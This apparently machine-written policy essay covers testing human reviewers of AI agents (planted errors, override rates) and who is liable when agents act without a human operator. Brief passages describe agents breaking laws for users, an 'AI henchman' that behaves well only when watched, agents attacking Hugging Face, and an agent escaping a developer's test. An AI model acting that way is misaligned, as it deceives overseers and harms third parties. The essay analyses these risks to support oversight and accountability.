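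In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment software rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. It also rejects the argument that humans were involved because they designed the scoring. But it doesn't specify how long the manager would have to spend on an application for the review to count.

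More detail should follow from the ICO, which published draft guidance in March 2026 and plans a statutory code. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its AI guidance as forthcoming. It also asked companies for evidence about AI agents by 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). California's rules, which apply from January 2027, are somewhat more specific. The human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

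### What to check, and which records to ask for

A regulator can work through five checks using documents that a well-run company should already have:

| Check | Record to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Logs of when the reviewer opened and decided each case | Dozens of approvals in the same minute |
| Independent information | Copies of what the reviewer saw, and a log of the files opened | The reviewer sees only the AI's own summary |
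| Competence | Qualifications, and results on cases with known answers | The only evidence is attendance at a training course |
| Power to refuse without penalty | Written authority, pay and promotion criteria, and what happened after each refusal | Targets reward speed, or managers routinely reverse refusals |
| Workload | Rotas, queue lengths, other duties, and results by hour of the shift | The reviewer catches fewer errors late in the day |

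The logs should record the time spent on each decision, because an average can hide the fact that a reviewer studied ten cases and approved the rest with little scrutiny. A reviewer can also easily fake this time by leaving a case open on the screen, so the regulator should compare it with the log of files opened.

Reviewers especially need independent information when they check an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. For example, if an agent reads kidney results from the wrong patient's file, the refill it proposes may still look sensible. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the right patient's file and preferably a record of the agent's steps.

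It is hard to judge from a policy document whether reviewers have the power to refuse. In 2019, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they wouldn't be penalised for overriding the software, according to Data Protection Report (2019). A regulator could compare the pay and promotion of reviewers who refuse most often with those of their colleagues, and interview some reviewers who have left.

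These records can prove that a reviewer is unable to do the job, but good records don't prove that the reviewer can do it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, participants ran tests and inspected the results, so their activity logs would have looked fine. But the participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others.

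### A reviewer with 48 seconds

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refills for many clinics like the one in the earlier examples, and the law requires a doctor to approve each refill. One doctor approves 600 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each if the doctor takes no breaks.

To find out whether 48 seconds is enough, the regulator could ask a few outside doctors to review a sample of the same cases carefully and time them. If they need three minutes on average, one doctor can properly review 160 refills a day, and 600 would take 30 hours.

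Now suppose 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, so the doctor sees six errors a day. If the doctor catches half, three get through each day, or about 750 in a working year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the drugs, but it is better than the six a day that would get through with no doctor. The company can't claim this benefit until somebody has measured how many errors the doctor catches.

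### Planted errors

The direct way to measure this is to insert cases with known errors and count how many the doctor stops. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The method avoids much of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the tester already knows the right answer.

A perfect score is stronger evidence of a reviewer's ability when the test contains more planted errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has only a 4.4% chance of catching 14 in a row (0.8^14), so catching all 14 supports, at 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 80%. A reviewer with an 80% detection rate would catch five out of five about a third of the time, and at the same confidence level a perfect score on five supports a rate of only about 55% or higher.

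| Planted errors caught | Lowest detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | About 55% |
| 14 of 14 | 80% |
| 21 of 22 | 80% |
| 45 of 50 | 80% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

A small test can also be unfair to the reviewer. A doctor who catches 90% of errors would miss at least one of the 14 planted errors about 77% of the time. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 45, the same doctor would pass about 62% of the time. A regulator that intends to penalise a company should use the larger test, and shouldn't treat one missed error as proof that the reviewer catches fewer than 80% of errors.

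The calculation assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Someone independent of the company should choose the planted errors, ideally from mistakes the agent has made. Planting one a day for 14 working days would be more realistic than planting all 14 in one day. Planting them all at once would more than triple the number of errors the doctor normally sees in a day, and people find things more easily when they are common. The doctor should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests, and the software has to block any planted refill before it reaches a pharmacy.

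Testers should count the refills the doctor stopped, since a doctor can notice a problem without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to verify them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the instances with a planted error, only slightly more often than when the AI was right (17%).

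Planted errors are a suitable test for people who approve cases one by one. Other laws require a human to take control when the system fails, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call handover in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A ship's master on land or a user-in-charge needs a drill that measures how quickly and safely they take over.

Tests of whether a required human can do the job still seem rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how reliably human reviewers at AI laboratories catch problems that automated monitors miss, and notes that nobody has published such a test. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, which either measures the reviewer's success rate or states it as an assumption.

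### Why the override rate proves little

Companies often report how often their reviewers overrule the machine. A low rate could mean that the reviewer is asleep or that the machine is nearly always right. A high rate isn't necessarily better, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. Four doctors reviewing the same 600 refills, six of them wrong, show why:

| Doctor | Refills stopped | Errors stopped, out of 6 |
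|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Catches every error and stops nothing else | 6 | 6 |
| Stops every hundredth refill without reading it | 6 | 0.06 on average |
| Stops 44% of errors and 10% of correct refills | About 62 | 2.6 on average |

The second and third doctors have the same override rate of 1%, but the third catches about one error every 17 working days. The last doctor, who looks the most diligent, misses more than half of the errors, and 59 patients a day don't get a refill they should have had.

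An override rate is informative only when compared with the agent's true error rate. Outside doctors could estimate that error rate by reviewing a random sample of cases without seeing what the agent or the first doctor decided. If they find that 1% of proposals are wrong and the first doctor stops only 0.1%, that doctor must be missing at least nine errors in ten. The sample has to be large, because at that rate 500 cases would contain only about five errors. The company should also record problems later found in refills the doctor approved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI-generated research work, including whether a human reviewed it and how long each defect went undiscovered.

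The same caution applies to the phrase "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment. A bank that almost always follows a score may be deferring to it, or may have looked at the applicant's finances and agreed. The ICO handled this well in 2019, when it warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the software and also couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

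### What to do when the reviewer fails

Suppose the doctor catches only seven of the 14 planted errors. The simplest remedy is to give each doctor fewer refills. At three minutes per refill, the company would need four doctors instead of one. Every patient would still get a human decision. That matters most when a mistake can't be undone or when the person deserves individual consideration, such as someone facing dismissal. But more time helps only if lack of time was the problem. A doctor who can't see the patient's file will probably miss the same errors in three minutes as in 48 seconds, so the regulator should repeat the test after the change.

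The company could instead have the doctor review only selected cases. Software could flag the 100 riskiest refills, and the doctor could check those and 20 others chosen at random, with four minutes for each. Suppose the flagged cases include four of the day's six errors and the doctor now catches 90% of those four. About 2.4 errors would get through each day instead of three, with no extra staff. The improvement is modest because nobody looks at most of the unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the same limit in a simulation of errors in US food aid payments. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review raised that to 27.

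The random cases are mainly for measuring what the flags miss. At 20 a day, they would reveal an error only about once in 12 working days, so the company would need months of results. Reviewing only selected refills also has a legal consequence, because the rest are solely automated decisions. If those decisions significantly affect patients, the company needs an exception under Article 22 in the EU or must apply the new safeguards in the UK.

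Reviewing decisions afterwards suits cases where the harm is reversible, as with Utah's acne creams. Patients don't have to wait for the review, and the reviewer may know things nobody knew at the time of the decision, such as how the patient reacted.

Another option is to give someone the power to stop the whole system. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, because the overseer looks for patterns across many cases. Six errors a day may look unrelated to a doctor who sees them one at a time. Someone who sees a month's errors together, about 125, might notice that 40 involve the same drug and suspend refills for it. This person needs the authority to make decisions that cost the company money, so it helps to write down in advance what error rate will trigger a suspension. The overseer can't protect a patient from an isolated mistake, though, and has to rely on somebody else to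 discover the errors.

Legislators can also drop the human requirement. This is most justified when tests show that the human adds almost nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Dropping the requirement would end the false assurance and free up money for better automatic checks. However, people would lose individual consideration unless they could still appeal to a human.

An appeals process needs testing too. Few appeals may mean that people are satisfied, or that they don't know how to appeal or are afraid to. *Just AI Governance* therefore recommends checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, and whether a different person really re-examines the case.

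## Choosing who answers when no human operated the system

A legislator who drops a human requirement still has to decide who will do what the operator did. It is tempting to look for one new party to put in the operator's place, but the six functions came together only because one person happened to supply them all. Their replacements can be different parties:

| Function | Possible substitute | Weakness |
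|---|---|---|
| An attributable act | The business that deploys the agent | Hard to trace when agents pass work to other agents |
| A state of mind | Objective standards for the people who built or ran the system | A poor basis for prison sentences |
| Certified competence | Official approval of the system, which its developer obtains | An update can make the approval out of date |
| Attention and control | Automatic checks, plus a tested reviewer where mistakes are irreversible | Checks may miss mistakes that nobody anticipated |
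| Someone to sanction | A company whose permission a regulator can restrict | A suspension also hurts customers who did nothing wrong |
| Someone to pay | The deployer or developer, with compulsory insurance | Policies have limits and exclusions |

British road law divides responsibility between an authorised self-driving entity, which answers for the driving, and a user-in-charge, who answers for the seat belts. Each party may blame the other, so the statute has to be clear about where each one's duties end.

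### The business that deploys the agent

A patient who gets the wrong tablets knows the clinic's name but may never learn which model the clinic's agent runs on. The clinic also chose the agent's task and limits, and it benefits from the agent's work. The UNCITRAL Model Law attributes contracts to the user for similar reasons.

Courts can reach the same result without a new statute. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves.

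That case was relatively easy because Google both built the system and offered it to the public. A clinic that rents its agent can't retrain the model. If a court makes the clinic pay for a fault in the model, the clinic can cancel its subscription, but the fault will keep harming other clinics' patients. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. Deployer liability therefore works best for mistakes in how a business uses an agent, such as giving it the bank password and no spending limit.

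### The developer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose a fault in one model costs 10,000 clinics an average of $500 a year each, or $5 million in total. Checks to catch the fault would cost each clinic $2,000 a year, more than they would save. The developer could remove the fault for $1 million.

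If only the clinics are liable, the fault may go unfixed. They could demand a repair or switch suppliers, but only if they knew about the fault, and a small clinic has little power to negotiate a large developer's standard terms.

The figures would be different if the fault lay in how each clinic had set up its agent. A model that books flights safely may be dangerous when it handles prescriptions, and its developer may not know that anyone uses it that way. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download can't update the copies. Making developers pay for all the harm would also reward careless deployers, and could drive developers out of fields like medicine where agents might do a lot of good.

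The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, tries to settle who is liable when no human operated the system. It has four grounds for liability: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it (Senate Judiciary Committee summary). A deployer that did neither could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The solvency condition is worth copying, because without it a victim could be left with only a claim against a bankrupt start-up.

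### A named individual

A chief executive can't treat a criminal record as a cost of doing business, as a company can a fine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the national supermarket chain Acme Markets, because rats had got into food at a Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, had delegated the cleaning to others. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

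The *Park* rule avoids much of the unfairness of the moral crumple zone because it holds people liable for what they had the power to prevent, not for being present. But it fits AI agents less well than warehouses. An inspector can see rat droppings and tell the president about them, whereas nobody can inspect everything an agent might do next month. A company could also appoint a junior "responsible person" with no budget. A statute that names an individual should therefore choose someone who can stop the system, and hold that person responsible for decisions such as when to launch it, not for every output.

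### An insurer or a fund

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, even if no one was careless. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to hire an expert to find a fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. No car yet qualifies as self-driving under the Act, so the scheme is untested.

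Insurance pays for harm, but it prevents harm only if insurers can tell safe agents from dangerous ones and charge accordingly. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and some would rather not cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Very large losses are even harder to handle, because a company with a $10 million policy and few other assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $10 million one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, on the ground that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure them. But the developer might not be able to pay either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University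 of Houston, suggested in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

### The agent itself

Legal personality is one of two quite different ways to make an agent answerable. It would give the agent rights as well as duties, so that it could own property, make contracts and be a defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it, and Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

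Supporters of legal personality compare an agent to a company, which is also an artificial person and gives victims somebody to sue. But an agent has only the money that somebody gives it. If the clinic put $10,000 in its agent's account and the agent did $1 million of damage, the patient would lose $990,000 unless she could also sue the clinic. Companies create the same problem, but a court can at least fine or imprison their directors. Legal personality would mainly help the clinic limit its own liability.

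*Law-Following AI* makes a narrower proposal. Agents would become "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. The law would require developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. The article contrasts these agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its user, and so might forge a prescription if it expected never to get caught.

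This duty could prevent harm rather than compensate for it, which matters most where lawsuits are weak. The article's main example is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state. Someone who wanted to use an agent in such a setting might first have to show that it follows the law. The duty would replace some of the competence and self-control expected of a human operator, but it would not provide money to pay victims, and the article presents it as a complement to holding people liable.

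The main difficulty with requiring agents to follow the law is that an agent can understand a rule and still break it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A regulator would need a test that distinguishes an agent that follows the law from one that would break it for someone but behaves well when it knows it is being watched. The regulator would also need to choose which laws to test. The article gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and it would let agents take some legal risks. It leaves open when agents should have to meet these requirements outside high-stakes work.

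### Two laws that have already chosen

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, a company might have argued that its agent's decision was an intervening cause, meaning a later independent event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the injury.

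The law removes an excuse but creates no new ground for liability. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian in Sacramento. The delivery company can't defend itself by saying the robot acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that the manufacturer was at fault. If both companies took reasonable care, a negligence claim may fail just as it would have before.

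The EU's revised product liability directive goes further by specifying who pays. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In the Law Commission's example of the carefully tested robot that injures a baby, the parents would have a much better claim under this rule than in negligence.

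Several details deal with problems particular to AI:

- A court considers a product's ability to keep learning after sale when it decides whether the product is defective.
- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that come from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply security updates.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer.
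- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
- A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

The last two address much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint. But the directive protects only individuals, and covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data that the individual doesn't use solely for work. The patient who took the wrong tablets could claim under it, but the clinic that overpaid for gloves and the investor who lost money on shares could not. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit that defence. A developer whose model does something entirely new will probably rely on it, and courts will have to decide how much testing establishes the state of knowledge.

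### Lawsuits or new rules in Washington

The US has no equivalent federal law, and in autumn 2026 the White House argued that the country needed little new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

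Lawsuits can only do this job if victims can win them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, which could help, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the override reached laws like AB 316, Congress would remove some of the liability the White House wants to rely on.

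Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want both civil and criminal liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose intent requirement fits rogue agents badly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would hold users liable for deploying agents recklessly and companies liable for designing them recklessly. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reports that developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

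"Should have known" is close to a negligence standard. That is reasonable for compensation and would fill a gap, but it is a low standard for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The bill would be better if its criminal part required actual knowledge or recklessness from developers too.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that Congress should impose strict liability on developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in October that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

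| Proposal | Who would answer | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who modify or misuse a system | Negligence, warranty or strict liability | Introduced in 2025 |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Developers and deployers | Negligence, warranty or strict liability for developers | Discussion draft, 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and users of agents | Recklessness or missing safeguards | Announced in October 2026 |
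| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these. Accounts differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have, while LaCasse says only that they plan to. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control. Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation then, but Trump opposes mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

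### Is existing tort law enough?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes the best academic case for relying mainly on existing law. It argues that scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is. For example, it can be hard to prove that a model's error caused a particular injury, but courts have long faced the same problem in medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with perfect treatment.

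One of Herbosch's refinements is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. US law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, from a design defect, such as a bottle shape that always cracks. A seller is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, but a design defect claim often requires proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. Under Herbosch's proposal, a victim who proved that the training data was inadequate would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

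On the other side, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants three changes to the law. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds essential gaps, especially for developers.

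They disagree mostly about harm that occurs even though everyone was careful, or that the victim can't trace to carelessness. Herbosch is probably right about an ordinary accident in which a clinic's agent injures a patient, since the patient can sue the clinic and courts know how to judge medical care. His argument is weaker when a developer's own agent escapes from a test and harms a stranger, who has no contract with the developer and can't see what happened inside its laboratory. Most US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which hacked companies often suffer. California's case against OpenAI will test how far existing law reaches, but the state is using powers that a private victim mostly lacks.

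A sensible compromise would keep the negligence standard for deployers and make developers strictly liable to strangers for what their agents do during the developers' own tests. Nobody else could have prevented that harm, and the developer can choose not to run the test.

### An order of decision, applied to a tax return

A drafter can take the choices in this order:

1. Name the function that is missing.
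2. Find who can supply it at the lowest cost.
3. Check that this party can pay and can change the system.
4. Draft the rule.

Suppose the owner of a small bakery in the US tells an agent to do her taxes. The agent reads her bank records, claims a credit she doesn't qualify for, signs with her electronic PIN and files the return. She has underpaid by $10,000. The IRS can demand that sum with interest, plus a 20% penalty of $2,000.

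She owed the $10,000 in tax anyway, so payment isn't a missing function. Attribution is fairly easy too, since she authorised the agent to file. But the person who signs a return declares under penalty of perjury that they have examined it, and nobody examined this one. The missing functions are therefore competence and attention, and the $2,000 penalty falls on someone who could not have spotted the mistake.

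She could ask the IRS to waive the penalty because she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a professional adviser can qualify as reasonable cause, but in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a man who blamed his tax software, remarking that such software is only as good as the information people put into it. That reasoning assumes that a human typed in the figures, but the bakery's agent gathered them itself and chose how to apply the law to them.

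The law could hold responsible whoever can prevent the error most cheaply. The owner could pay an accountant perhaps $300 to check the return, but then she would hardly need the agent. The company that sells the tax agent can test once, for all its customers, whether the agent applies the tax rules correctly. The owner can still prevent errors most cheaply when they involve facts that only she knows, such as cash sales that never reached the bank.

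*Ability to pay and to change the system.* If the agent makes the same mistake on 1,000 returns, the penalties total $2 million. A large software company can pay that, but a start-up may need insurance. The company also has to be able to correct the agent. If it rents the underlying model from another developer, it can still add its own checks, refuse to file returns that claim the credit, and use its contract to recover the penalties from that developer.

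*The draft.* The rule could then provide that:

- A return filed by software with the taxpayer's authority is the taxpayer's return, and the taxpayer owes the tax and interest.
- The taxpayer declares only that the information he or she supplied is true and complete.
- The company that provides the agent owes any accuracy penalty for errors that did not come from that information.
- The company must pass a set of test returns before each tax season and after major updates, keep a record of where each figure came from, and carry insurance.
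- The IRS can suspend the company's right to file.

The test would extend an existing IRS requirement that software companies submit sample returns before they can file electronically. The 75% penalty for fraud should still require a person who meant to cheat. If the agent invented a receipt without anyone's knowledge, the company would owe the 20% penalty.

Some mistakes will be hard to classify. The owner might label a family holiday "travel" in her accounts, and the agent might deduct it without asking. The company's records should show what she entered and whether the agent asked her about it. If the company hasn't kept those records, it should pay the penalty.
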